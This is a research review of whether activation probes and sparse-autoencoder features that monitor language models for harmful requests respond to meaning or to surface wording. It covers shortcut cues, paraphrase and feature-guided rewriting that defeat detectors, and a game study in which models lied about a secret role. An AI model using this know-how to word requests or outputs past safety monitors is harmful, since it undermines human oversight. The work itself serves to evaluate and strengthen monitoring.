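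A large language model might recognize a disguise without special training. To test this, Wan, Li and Huang collected Chinese-language Google Maps reviews of American businesses for *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026). Some reviewers hide complaints from the owner by writing them in code. For example, a customer writes "newspaper eat" (*bao chi*) because it sounds like the Chinese for "not tasty" (*bu hao chi*) said quickly. Of the 7,744 reviews in the dataset, 900 contain coded language. The researchers gave five language models a definition of coded language and some examples, and asked which reviews were coded.

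| Model | Share of coded reviews found | Share of alarms that were correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79% | 77% | 0.78 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 92% | 67% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5-mini | 80% | 69% | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43% | 80% | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 35% | 0.46 |

The larger models, all from 2025, found most of the codes, but false alarms would be a serious problem in practice. If Gemini's figures apply to the whole dataset, they imply an FPR of about 6%. Coded reviews make up 12% of the dataset, but only 0.35% (19 of 5,391) of the restaurant reviews that Wan and colleagues read without preselection. At that frequency, Gemini would raise about 18 false alarms for every coded review it caught. The real ratio may be somewhat lower, since some uncoded reviews were in the dataset only because they resembled coded ones.

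The share of codes found may also be too high, because the researchers located most coded reviews by searching for known codes, so new inventions are probably underrepresented. Even so, 111 of the 184 distinct codes in the dataset appeared only once. The most common code, which appeared 102 times, was a cute spelling of an ordinary grammatical particle and gave moderators no reason to act.

Wan and colleagues also tested whether models understood the reviews by asking them to predict the star rating, first with the codes and then with plain language in their place. GPT-5-mini's mean squared error was 0.68 with the codes and 0.55 without them, while Qwen's was 1.90 and 1.27. DeepSeek did about equally well either way. The codes therefore reduced the smaller models' understanding considerably and the larger models' little or not at all, at least for the general sentiment of a review.

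### What carries over to activation monitors

The meaning of a text is little evidence of who wrote it, so an AI-text detector has to rely on style and word choice, which a paraphrase changes. When one model rewrites another's text, it also becomes the author of the new wording. A harmful request is still harmful after any faithful paraphrase, so paraphrasing should weaken a monitor that responded to the request's meaning much less than it weakened the AI-text detectors. But the hate-speech classifiers were also trained to detect something that depended on meaning, and they still relied on individual words.

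The simplest alterations should work less well against an activation monitor. A word-based classifier can't use spellings it hasn't seen, but a language model can often still recover the meaning, as the larger models did with the coded reviews. That doesn't show that a probe would detect the meaning in the activations. Heavy rewriting is also a bigger problem for the user here than for a student, who can still hand in an essay whose meaning has drifted, because a model that receives a garbled request answers the garbled version.

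Feedback should help an evader whether the detector uses text or activations. The blind rows of the table are the closer comparison for an ordinary chatbot user, who doesn't see the monitor's score, and the guided rows are closer for someone who does. The results on transfer between detectors are harder to apply to activation monitors. Transfer was strong when two detectors relied on similar properties of a text and weak when they didn't, and finding out which is true of a text classifier and a probe requires testing both on the same paraphrases.

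Paraphrase can also weaken detectors that use activations. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) describes a method that uses a model's activations to attribute text to it. The method became less accurate when another model had paraphrased both the human and AI-written texts, while a conventional watermark was largely unaffected. The watermark detector uses only the text, but it held up better because the paraphrase left most of the watermark's signal in place.

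## Whether probes detect meaning or wording

A probe could come to rely on particular words, as the hate-speech classifiers that Gröndahl and colleagues tested did. It is trained on requests, some of which are labeled harmful, and it could match those labels by detecting a feature of the wording that the harmful requests happen to share instead of the harm itself.

### How a probe comes to rely on a cue

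In a simplified example, each activation has only two numbers. One measures a cue, such as the template "How to make a ...", and the other measures meaning, here whether the request is harmful. In the training data, every harmful prompt has a cue value of 3 and a meaning value of 1, and every harmless prompt has 0 for both. Training a probe on this data produces weights of 0.9 for the cue and 0.3 for the meaning, with a constant of −1.5. The table compares this probe with one that has the same constant but weights of 0 for the cue and 3 for the meaning.

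| Prompt | Cue | Meaning | Score, trained probe | Score, meaning-only probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with the cue | 3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Harmless, without the cue | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Harmful, cue reworded away | 0 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| Harmless, with the cue | 3 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.18 |

The training data contains only prompts like those in the top two rows, where the probes give identical scores, so neither training nor testing on this kind of data can distinguish the probes. In the other two rows, at a threshold of 0.5, the trained probe misses the reworded harmful prompt and flags the harmless one.

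Training produces the worse probe because the cue is the easier signal to use. All pairs of weights that satisfy 3 × (cue weight) + (meaning weight) = 3 fit the training data equally well. Developers usually add a penalty on the sum of the squared weights to keep the probe from fitting noise. That sum is 9 for the meaning-only probe and 0.9, the lowest possible value, for the trained one. Adding harmless prompts with the cue and harmful prompts without it would shift the weight onto meaning, but developers can only do this for cues they have thought of.

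Real activations don't have a separate number for each cue, but the same thing can happen along directions in activation space, and the cue can be trivial. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, trained probes on AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, and Alpaca, a collection of ordinary ones. Every AdvBench prompt in the study ended in a full stop, compared with 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts. A classifier using only the final punctuation separated the two with an AUROC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer removed that punctuation before training any probes.

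*They Infer What You Meant* (2026), a study of how models represent what a user wants from a message, includes a deliberately flawed test to show how a probe can score well by detecting wording instead of meaning. In that test, each intent had its own distinctive opening words, and a probe was 100% accurate at every layer. The main experiment avoids this problem by testing the probe only on groups of phrasings that were missing from its training data.

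### Probes on unfamiliar datasets

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, looked for this kind of failure in probes for harmful requests. They trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to distinguish one set of harmful prompts from one set of harmless prompts using the last layer's activation at each prompt's final token. It was more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two sets.

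They then tested probes on datasets not used in training. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table gives the range across seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

| Harmful training prompts | HarmBench prompts caught | AdvBench prompts caught | False alarms on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 11–31% | 12–43% | 12–21% |
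| ForbiddenQuestions | 0–8% | 0–15% | 5–11% |

Wang and colleagues report these results as accuracies. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them is the true positive rate. Dolly contains only harmless prompts, so the false positive rate is 100% minus the accuracy. Most of the errors were therefore harmful requests that the probes missed. Using a larger model didn't reliably help.

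For six of the seven models, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones. A badly placed threshold can make a good probe miss many harmful requests, but it shouldn't make the probe flag harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. Grammatical form may explain this result. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist largely of instructions. A probe could therefore separate its two training sets by detecting questions, and would then miss AdvBench's harmful instructions. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

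Reading a different layer didn't solve the problem. With BeaverTailsEval as the harmful training set, probes on three models detected 23% to 33% of AdvBench at the first layer, 32% to 46% at a middle layer and 34% to 43% at the last. On familiar data, the first-layer probes were already 94% to 98% accurate, although the model has barely begun to combine the words by then. This suggests that the harmful and harmless datasets differ in some simple way.

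The probes missed a distinction that the models themselves could make. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether each prompt was malicious, the models answered correctly for at least 96% of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench and for nearly all of those in Alpaca and Dolly.

Llorente-Saguer's probes did far better on unfamiliar data. After training on 100 prompts from AdvBench and 100 from Alpaca, they separated HarmBench and another unfamiliar harmful dataset from harmless prompts with average AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.98 across 12 small models. The two studies are hard to compare because AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks prompts, while Wang and colleagues' results also depend on a threshold kept from training, which may not suit new data. Training on AdvBench may also prepare a probe for HarmBench better than training on a collection of questions does.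 The collapse that Wang and colleagues found depends on the training data, and other probes may not share it.

### Templates and alarming words

Wang and colleagues also tried to find out what their probes relied on. They first trained a much simpler detector, Naive Bayes, on counts of single words and short word sequences. On familiar data its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%, close to that of the probes. Wording alone is therefore enough to separate these datasets, but the probes may still rely on something else, since two detectors can reach similar accuracy for different reasons.

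In a more informative experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each prompt with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and word count the same, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes' accuracy on these "cleaned" prompts was between 8% and 37%.

Once the harmful words are removed from a prompt, its correct label is "harmless", so an accuracy of 24% means that the probe still flagged 76% of these cleaned prompts. The paper's discussion is inconsistent about this label, but its follow-up experiment clearly counts the cleaned prompts as harmless. The probes therefore responded more to the template than to the noun.

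For the follow-up, GPT-4o reworded the cleaned prompts to change their sentence patterns but not their harmless meaning. The table converts the accuracies into false alarms.

| Model | Source of prompts | Cleaned prompts flagged | Flagged after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 76% | 17% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 76% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 79% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 79% | 2% |
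| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 74% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 64% | 0% |

This is strong evidence that a paraphrase can change a probe's classification without changing what the user is asking for. Wang and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to preserve the meaning of its input, which was the cleaned text (the instructions are in the paper's appendix). However, the experiment concerns only false alarms. In terms of the toy example, it removed the cue from harmless prompts, whereas evasion requires removing it from harmful ones. If the template adds as much to a harmful prompt's score, removing it should lower that score too. But the harmful words might still keep the score above the threshold, and Wang and colleagues didn't measure this.

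The cleaning process also complicates the result. Wang and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to choose harmless words that sounded or looked like the originals, and gave "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money". Some cleaned prompts must have been odd, and a probe may have flagged them partly because they looked nothing like ordinary instructions. The paraphrase may have removed that oddness along with the template. Final punctuation could also have affected the AdvBench results, since Wang and colleagues describe no step that removed it. It can't explain the HarmBench results, because Llorente-Saguer found no final punctuation in that dataset, and the probes flagged its cleaned prompts about as often as AdvBench's.

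Wang and colleagues also tested the probes on XSTest, a dataset of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes flagged between 40% and 80% of these prompts, much as a keyword filter might.

Other probes have handled XSTest well, so probes don't inevitably flag harmless prompts for containing words like "kill". Llorente-Saguer's probes ranked harmful prompts above XSTest's harmless ones with an average AUROC of at least 0.975. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, set thresholds meant to catch 95% of harmful requests and found false alarms on at most 1.2% of XSTest prompts. Both researchers removed the final punctuation and took the highest value of each number in the activation across the whole prompt, instead of reading only the last token. They also used different models and classifiers from Wang and colleagues, so it isn't clear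 which difference mattered.

Probes that watch for help with weapons, such as chemical and biological agents, can raise false alarms when experts use sensitive terms for legitimate purposes. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, studied probes that score each token as the conversation proceeds. Existing probes often relied on a few high-scoring tokens, and the false alarms persisted even when developers had trained the probe on a large amount of harmless scientific text. Such a probe might also miss some harmful conversations that avoid those terms, but false alarms on harmless text don't show how many.

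### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

A probe that raises few false alarms on XSTest might still be detecting a prompt's topic rather than harm. A request to write malware and a request to analyze malware after a break-in share much of their vocabulary. Training on AdvBench and Alpaca does little to teach a probe to distinguish them, because Alpaca's harmless prompts are mostly about other topics.

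Schwarz tested this with pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, that shared a topic and similar phrasing but asked for different actions. Language models wrote the pairs, and Schwarz checked every one by hand. The main set contained 70 pairs. Schwarz trained a probe on each of five models with AdvBench and Alpaca. For comparison, Schwarz also trained two classifiers on the text alone, one based on words and the other on short runs of characters.

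On unrelated harmful and harmless prompts, the probes had AUROCs above 0.99 and the text classifiers about 0.98. On the matched pairs, the probes fell to between 0.70 and 0.86, while the text classifiers fell to 0.54 and 0.57, barely better than guessing. The probes evidently detected something that the text classifiers didn't get from the words alone. The probes scored the harmful request higher in 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs, depending on the model.

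But the probes were of little use for deciding what to block. At the thresholds Schwarz set beforehand, they caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. Other types of classifier trained on the same activations flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests, but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

A probe that follows the topic will raise false alarms for security researchers, but a user can't easily evade it by rewording, since a faithful paraphrase keeps the topic. The classifiers with fewer false alarms are more worrying for evasion, because they missed many openly harmful requests that nobody had written to fool them.

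Schwarz then trained new classifiers on the matched pairs, using three of the models. The topic could no longer predict the label, as in the toy example when the training data breaks the link between cue and harm. The classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.98 or more on pairs left out of training, and those trained on the main set reached 0.93 to 0.98 on two other collections. The activations therefore contained the distinction, but the earlier training data had not led the probes to use it. Some of the improvement may still come from wording. Text-only classifiers trained on matched pairs reached 0.87 to 0.96 across Schwarz's four collections, so harmful and harmless requests still differed noticeably in wording.

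### Deliberately misleading queries

*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on queries designed to mislead anything that relies on surface cues. The probes predict what an AI agent would need to do to answer a query, not whether the query is harmful. The three yes-or-no predictions are whether the agent must look up outside information, whether it must calculate or otherwise process anything, and whether it must change something in the world, such as by booking a flight.

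The researchers trained the probes on 1,600 queries, with equal numbers for each of the eight combinations of answers to the three judgements. Half the queries came from groups in which the same scenario appeared once with each combination, so the topic was of little use in predicting the answers. They then had GPT-5 write queries whose wording suggested the wrong answer on one of the judgements. For example, one query mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a need to check live inventory, but the query already states the number the user asks for. Claude Sonnet 5 checked the labels, and 220 queries passed.

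The table shows how often each method got all three judgements right. The probe results are for Llama 3.1 8B, and guessing would score 12.5%.

| Method | Ordinary queries | Misleading queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 94% | 60% |
| Counts of words and word pairs | 83% | 39% |
| Words plus short runs of characters | 86% | 36% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84% | 37% |

A sentence embedding is a vector that a separate model computes to summarize a sentence. The probe's advantage over these text-based methods grew from 8 to 22 percentage points when the wording became misleading, and probes on three other models gave similar results. This growing advantage is hard to explain if probes only count words. But the probe lost 34 points, so the misleading wording affected it too.

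Of the three judgements, the probe did best on whether a query involves changing the world. On queries designed to mislead about this, it was right 97% of the time, compared with 79% for the best text-based method. But this judgement is also the one most closely tied to wording. Choo and colleagues defined the label by the literal verbs in the query, so "find a hotel" doesn't count as a change even if the user plans to book one. On the other two judgements, the probe scored 73% and 67%, against 65% and 56% for the best text-based method in each case. Those smaller leads are better evidence that the probe detected meaning.

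The results may not carry over to harmful requests, because needing a calculation is a different property from being dangerous. Choo and colleagues also balanced their training data more carefully than developers of harm probes often do. Their experiment shows that a linear probe can detect much more than word counts, but it doesn't show that typical harm probes do.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

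A developer can check whether a probe has learned a dataset's quirks by testing it on a dataset it has never seen. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) systematically tests probes for harmful requests and for attempts to hijack or trick a model in this way. It uses leave-one-dataset-out testing, which means training a probe on every dataset but one, testing it on the one left out, and repeating the process until each dataset has been left out once.

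Ordinary cross-validation instead pools all the datasets and holds back a random share of the prompts for testing. The test prompts then come from the same sources as the training prompts, so the probe can get the label right just by recognizing the source. Six of Fomin's 17 test datasets contained only malicious prompts, and five contained only harmless ones. A classifier trained to identify a prompt's source from its activation was right 89% of the time.

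On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 when Fomin left out whole datasets. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. These drops are much smaller than those Wang and colleagues found, probably in part because Fomin trained the probes on many sources instead of two.

The average combines very different results across datasets. At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe caught 91% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench, although both consist of harmful requests. Even the 91% depended on related training data. When Fomin left both AdvBench and HarmBench out of training at once, the probe caught 45% of harmful requests, down from 71%. This supports the suspicion that Llorente-Saguer's probes did well on HarmBench partly because they were trained on AdvBench.

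Fomin looked for the cause of the drop among the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). After training a classifier on these features, he measured how much each feature's weight depended on any single dataset:

retention = the lowest value, over all datasets, of (weight with that dataset left out) / (weight with all datasets)

If a feature has a weight of 2 in the full classifier but only 0.1 when one dataset is left out, its retention is 0.05, and nearly all its apparent value came from that dataset. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this definition, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama (28%) were shortcuts, compared with 44% on Gemma-3-27B. The Llama figure falls to 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and rises to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

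Removing all 14 shortcuts changed the average AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, so Fomin doesn't claim that they explain the drop. Shortcuts may still have contributed to it. Fomin suggests that the remaining features compensated for the missing ones, and they could have done so by carrying the same cues. Some of the drop may also come from the different kinds of attack in the datasets, since a probe that has never seen an instruction hidden in an email may have no basis for recognizing one.

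Fomin also tried removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified which dataset a prompt came from. Accuracy on unfamiliar datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The removed directions evidently also help to show whether a prompt is malicious, so a developer can't delete the information about its source without losing some of that signal. None of the seven remedies in the study, which included giving some datasets more weight in training, improved accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

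Comparison with a text classifier suggests that many of the harmful requests the probe missed were not especially hard to recognize. At a false positive rate of 3%, LlamaGuard, a language model that Meta trained to classify unsafe text, caught 97% of the harmful requests, while the probe caught 64%. The probe was much better at finding malicious instructions hidden in material such as emails and code. It caught 60% of them, while LlamaGuard caught 27%. LlamaGuard's training concentrated on harmful conversations, so each detector did better than the other on the kind of attack its training had prepared it for.

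Even small changes in a probe's design can affect which wording it misses. When Fomin read the activation at the end of the formatted prompt instead of the end of the user's message, detection rose from 43% to 65% on HarmBench but fell from 71% to 29% on malicious emails in another dataset. On a third dataset, of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, detection was 99% for Llama and 0% for the smallest Qwen model. A user who can't see the score would struggle to guess which wording a given probe misses, as would a developer who had tested it only on familiar data.

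In later work with the same method, David and Fomin (2026, *Prompted to Discriminate*) appended a short instruction to classify the request, which raised the probe's AUROC on unfamiliar datasets by up to about four points. The instruction worked about as well when it named the classes only "A" and "B" as when it named them "malicious" and "benign", so David and Fomin do not claim that the improved probe detects harmfulness itself.

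## Sparse features that respond to particular words

Fomin used SAE features to look for shortcuts in a probe. When a monitor uses such features directly, researchers can study each one separately, which should make it easier to learn what the monitor responds to. But the usual method of choosing features can select ones that respond to particular words, and SAE training may encourage such features to form.

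### Training an SAE and choosing features

Developers train an SAE on activations from a large amount of text. If ĥ is the SAE's approximation of an activation h, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the feature values, training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its strength. Activating a feature therefore lowers the total loss only if it reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty. TopK SAEs use a fixed limit instead of a penalty. The encoder scores every feature, and only the k highest-scoring features can be active.

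Nothing in this training refers to harm or deception, so developers have to find the relevant features afterwards. A common method is to compare how often features are active on two collections of text. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) finds features that are active much more often on toxic examples than on clean ones and uses them directly as detectors.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined what the method finds when the behaviour is reasoning. Earlier studies had reported "reasoning features", which supposedly reflect a model working through a problem step by step. Ma and colleagues compared 1,000 passages of written-out reasoning with 1,000 passages of general web text, each up to 64 tokens long. They took a feature's highest value in each passage and calculated Cohen's d:

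d = (mean on reasoning − mean on other text) / pooled standard deviation

A feature that averages 6 on reasoning text and 2 on other text, with a standard deviation of 5 in both groups, has a d of 0.8, which is conventionally considered large. For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, the researchers kept the 100 features with the highest d. The average d of these features ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 across the 14 main combinations.

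A high d shows that a feature distinguishes the two collections, but not what the feature responds to. Written-out reasoning often contains words like "wait" and "let", so a feature that responds only to "wait" could have a high d. The choice of features also depended heavily on the data. In their six comparisons on Google's Gemma-3 models, Ma and colleagues each time selected 100 features with difficult maths problems and 100 with general questions. The two lists had only 11 to 32 features in common.

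### Why a sparsity penalty favours a stable cue

Ma and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to explain why an SAE might represent the cue better than the behaviour. They write the activation on reasoning text as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction of a cue, such as "wait", that looks much the same every time it occurs. The vector g represents everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another, such as phrasing and the division into steps. It is random, has an average squared length of 1, and is spread evenly over n other directions that are orthogonal to v₁ and to each other. The numbers a and b set the sizes of the two parts. The SAE has one feature for every direction, so without a penalty it could reconstruct h perfectly.

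With the penalty, the best value for each feature is the size of h along the feature's direction, moved towards zero by λ/2, or zero if that size is less than λ/2. The cue is one large number, so most of it remains, while the variation is spread over many small numbers, most of which become zero.

For example, suppose the cue has size 1, the variation has size 0.1 in each of 100 directions, and λ is 0.5. The two have the same total squared size, since 100 × 0.1² = 1, so representing either in full would remove 1 from the error. But representing the cue would add 0.5 to the penalty, while representing the variation would add 0.5 × 100 × 0.1 = 5. The sum of error and penalty is lowest when the SAE gives the cue a value of 0.75 and drops the variation.

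In the actual model the sizes are random, so some of them exceed the cutoff by chance. The theorem says that the squared length of the variation that survives is, on average, at most

b² · √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

As n grows, u grows and the bound shrinks very quickly. The table uses b = 1 and λ = 0.5 and also gives the exact average, from a formula in the proof. The cue keeps 56% of its squared length (0.75²) in every row.

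| Directions of variation (n) | Typical size in each | Variation kept | Theorem's upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 42% | above 100%, so no limit |
| 25 | 0.2 | 8% | 29% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.2% | 1.4% |

A similar theorem applies to TopK SAEs. If the variation is spread over 1,000 directions and only 10 features can be active, those features capture at most 17% of the variation.

The argument assumes that reasoning has no direction of its own. In the model, g averages to zero, so the cue is the only thing that all reasoning texts share. If reasoning also moved the activation consistently in one direction, an SAE could represent that as easily as the cue. The same is true of harm. Schwarz's classifiers could distinguish harmful from harmless requests on the same topic, which suggests that harm does have some consistent effect on activations. Ma and colleagues present the model as motivation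 for their experiments, not as a full account of how SAEs learn.

### Inserting a few words

In the first experiment, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short phrases on which each candidate feature was most active, and inserted a few of them into web text, typically three tokens in a passage of 64. They tried eight methods of insertion, compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones, and used the method that had the largest effect on the feature. The table combines the 1,400 results from the 14 main combinations.

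| Effect of insertion | Cohen's d | Share of results |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Negligible | below 0.2 | 26% |

The study's main finding is that insertion activated 45% to 90% of the candidate features, depending on the combination, if small effects are counted. Counting only medium and large effects, the range is 29% to 75%. If feature values followed a bell curve, a random altered passage would score above a random unaltered one only 56% of the time at an effect size (d) of 0.2, compared with 71% at 0.8.

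Dependence on individual words varies a good deal between models. In the other eight of the study's 22 configurations, the share of features with at least a small effect ranged from 43% to 96%. The shares were lowest in the older Gemma-2 models, where at most 8% of features showed a large effect.

A monitor that used one of the strongly affected features could raise a false alarm on unrelated text that contained words that activate it. But the experiment doesn't show that a user could keep the feature from activating by avoiding those words.

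### Paraphrases that silence a feature

The second experiment more closely resembles evasion. Ma and colleagues studied 248 features that insertion had barely affected. They showed Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, the texts and tokens that most activated each feature and asked it to guess what the feature responded to. Gemini then wrote texts that matched its guess but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased the original reasoning texts.

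A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the feature to more than half of the feature's maximum on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the feature stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini wrote five candidates of each type per round for up to ten rounds, stopping once it had three successes of each type.

One feature responded to first-person accounts containing words such as "first" and "effectively". It was active on a passage in which the writer works out how many stickers Jane has left after giving away 4 of her 7, and on a description of someone filtering a colony's water supply. But it was inactive on a paraphrase that explained the same subtraction without using "I".

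Ma and colleagues set three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature:

- It is reliably active on reasoning and much less active on other text.
- It is not active on text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning.
- Its activation stays about the same when a paraphrase changes the wording or style but preserves the logic.

None of the 248 features met all three criteria, and 236 of the negative verdicts had high confidence. The paper reports the number of rounds for 153 features. Three-quarters of these needed at most two rounds, and three reached the limit of ten.

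This is good evidence that paraphrase can stop such features from activating, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary paraphrase would. A feature failed the test if three of as many as 50 attempts succeeded, so it could fail and still be active on most paraphrases. Unlike an ordinary user, Gemini also saw which tokens activated the feature and could try again after a failure.

Some paraphrases also seem to have removed the reasoning. In one original, the writer describes thinking about which areas of AI have recently had the most attention, but the paraphrase only states that generative AI is advancing quickly. A feature that responds to reasoning should not activate on the paraphrase. Gemini both wrote the paraphrases and gave the final verdicts, so it may have missed such changes.

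### How features respond to ordinary rewording

Other studies have measured how reliably features respond when nobody is trying to suppress them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and checked how many also activated the feature. On average, 92% to 94% did in SAEs with about 65,000 features, and 85% to 87% did in SAEs with about a million.

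Most features were thus quite reliable, but even among the 1,347 with an apparently clear meaning, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts. The new texts were not the cause, because blinded human raters judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it.

A feature that responds to a single word can also score well on this test, because the new texts usually contain the word. The paper's example is a watermelon feature, and the new texts all mention watermelon. A high score therefore doesn't show that a feature would still respond to a paraphrase that avoided its word.

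*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) tested whether features from TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2 stay active when text is paraphrased. Common features, active at least half the time, stayed active on 96% to nearly 100% of paraphrases. Rare features, active between 0.5% and 5% of the time, stayed active on 59% to 65%, and on 47% in a larger test set. A feature for a specific kind of harm would probably be rare in ordinary traffic.

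Part of the problem is that the SAE keeps only the k highest-scoring features active. A paraphrase can raise the scores of other features and push one out of the top k, even if its own score hardly changes. In one example, a feature ranked 128th in an SAE that allowed 128 active features. After a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content, it ranked 155th and was no longer active. Features closest to the cutoff became inactive 94% of the time, and those farthest from it 0.6% of the time. A linear probe doesn't have this weakness, because its score isn't ranked against others.

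When Huang and colleagues raised the limit on active features from 32 to 128, the share of paraphrases on which rare features stayed active fell from 65% to 50%, because many more features then had scores close to the cutoff. They also trained an SAE to keep active features ranked above competing features after a paraphrase. This raised the share from 47% to 56% in the larger GPT-2 test but didn't help on Gemma-2-9B. On the small Qwen2.5-1.5B model, rare features already stayed active on 93% to 99% of paraphrases, so there was little to improve.

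### Deception, and classifiers that combine features

Ma and colleagues report results for single features chosen for reasoning, but they say that information about reasoning may be spread over many features.

Some early evidence suggests that single features also detect deception poorly. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had language models play a game in which lying about a secret role was the best way to win. They checked SAE features whose automatically generated labels mentioned deception or falsehood. Four of these, including one labelled "deception and betrayal", were inactive during most of the lies, while a feature for secrecy was reliably active. The samples were small, and the labels may have been wrong.

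When DeLeeuw and colleagues instead plotted many unlabelled features together, they could separate responses that carried out an insider trade from refusals. The features that differed most included ones for financial transactions and code for executing trades, so the plots may show a difference in topic. They also don't measure how accurate a detector would be on new cases.

Single features can also be less accurate than probes on raw activations. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested whether both could identify questions a model can answer. On familiar data, the best features were about 80% accurate and linear probes about 90%. On other datasets, the results varied widely, although a few features matched the probe.

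Classifiers that combine features come closer to matching ordinary probes but don't clearly improve on them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that classifiers using 16 or 128 features did somewhat worse than standard methods when training data was plentiful and balanced. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found that SAE features and raw activations worked about equally well for detecting lies. Matching raw activations is a weak result, though, because in the paper's tests on another model, a standard linear probe on raw activations had an average AUROC of 0.47 over four kinds of lie, slightly worse than guessing.

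### Rewriting text to change one feature

If a classifier uses many features, an evader has to change more than one of them. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues measured how precisely rewriting a text can change its features in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Their detectors run a text through Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, record the highest value of each SAE feature, and use a linear classifier to decide whether an AI wrote the text. A language model also writes a short description of each feature, so people can check what a decision was based on.

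Many of the most influential features respond to particular words or punctuation marks. In the detectors for AI-written peer reviews, one feature responds to the word "potential" and was active in about 93,000 AI-written reviews and 15,000 human ones. Another responds to opening square brackets and was active in 22,541 AI-written reviews but only 7 human ones. Relying on wording is less of a flaw in these and other AI-text detectors than in a harm monitor.

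In the first experiment, Dugan and colleagues gave a language model the description of one feature and asked it to rewrite a text to remove only that feature. They measured the change in each feature as a fraction of its typical value. The table shows the range across six versions of the detector for each type of text.

| Type of text | Change in targeted feature | Average change in other active features |
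|---|---|---|
| General text | 0.25–0.63 | 0.12–0.27 |
| Peer reviews | 0.41–0.74 | 0.07–0.19 |

Rewriting usually changed the targeted feature more than the others but rarely removed it completely. In the least precise case, the targeted feature changed by 0.25 and the others by 0.22. An average document has about 25 to 115 active features that affect the decision, depending on the detector. Small changes in all of them can add up to more than the intended change in one, although some will cancel out. In general text, many of the common features responded to punctuation or the ends of sentences, which a rewrite can rarely remove without changing the meaning.

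In the second experiment, a model rewrote whole documents to test whether the detectors would classify them as human. A plain request to make the text sound more human changed the verdict on at most 8.7% of AI-written documents. When the model was given the features that had contributed most to the verdict and could make up to three passes, success rates were 60% to 100%, according to the main text. These guided rewrites changed 11% to 38% of the words, compared with 24% to 39% for rewrites made without this information.

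The paper's appendix reports an exception in which one type of detector for peer reviews changed its verdict on only about 22% of documents after three guided passes. Dugan and colleagues attribute this to the number of features the detector used. Its evidence was spread over about 150 features that were active in most documents, while the rewriting model received only the ten that contributed most in each direction. Even a detector built from word-like features can therefore be hard to evade if no small group of features determines the verdict.

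## What typos and rewording do to a probe's reading

There is a good argument that rewording a harmful request should work poorly against activation monitors. The user still wants a useful answer, which the model can give only if it works out what the user is asking for. It has to do this in its activations, because nothing else connects the prompt to the reply. The meaning of the request must therefore be somewhere in the activations, whatever the wording, and a monitor that reads them should be able to find it.

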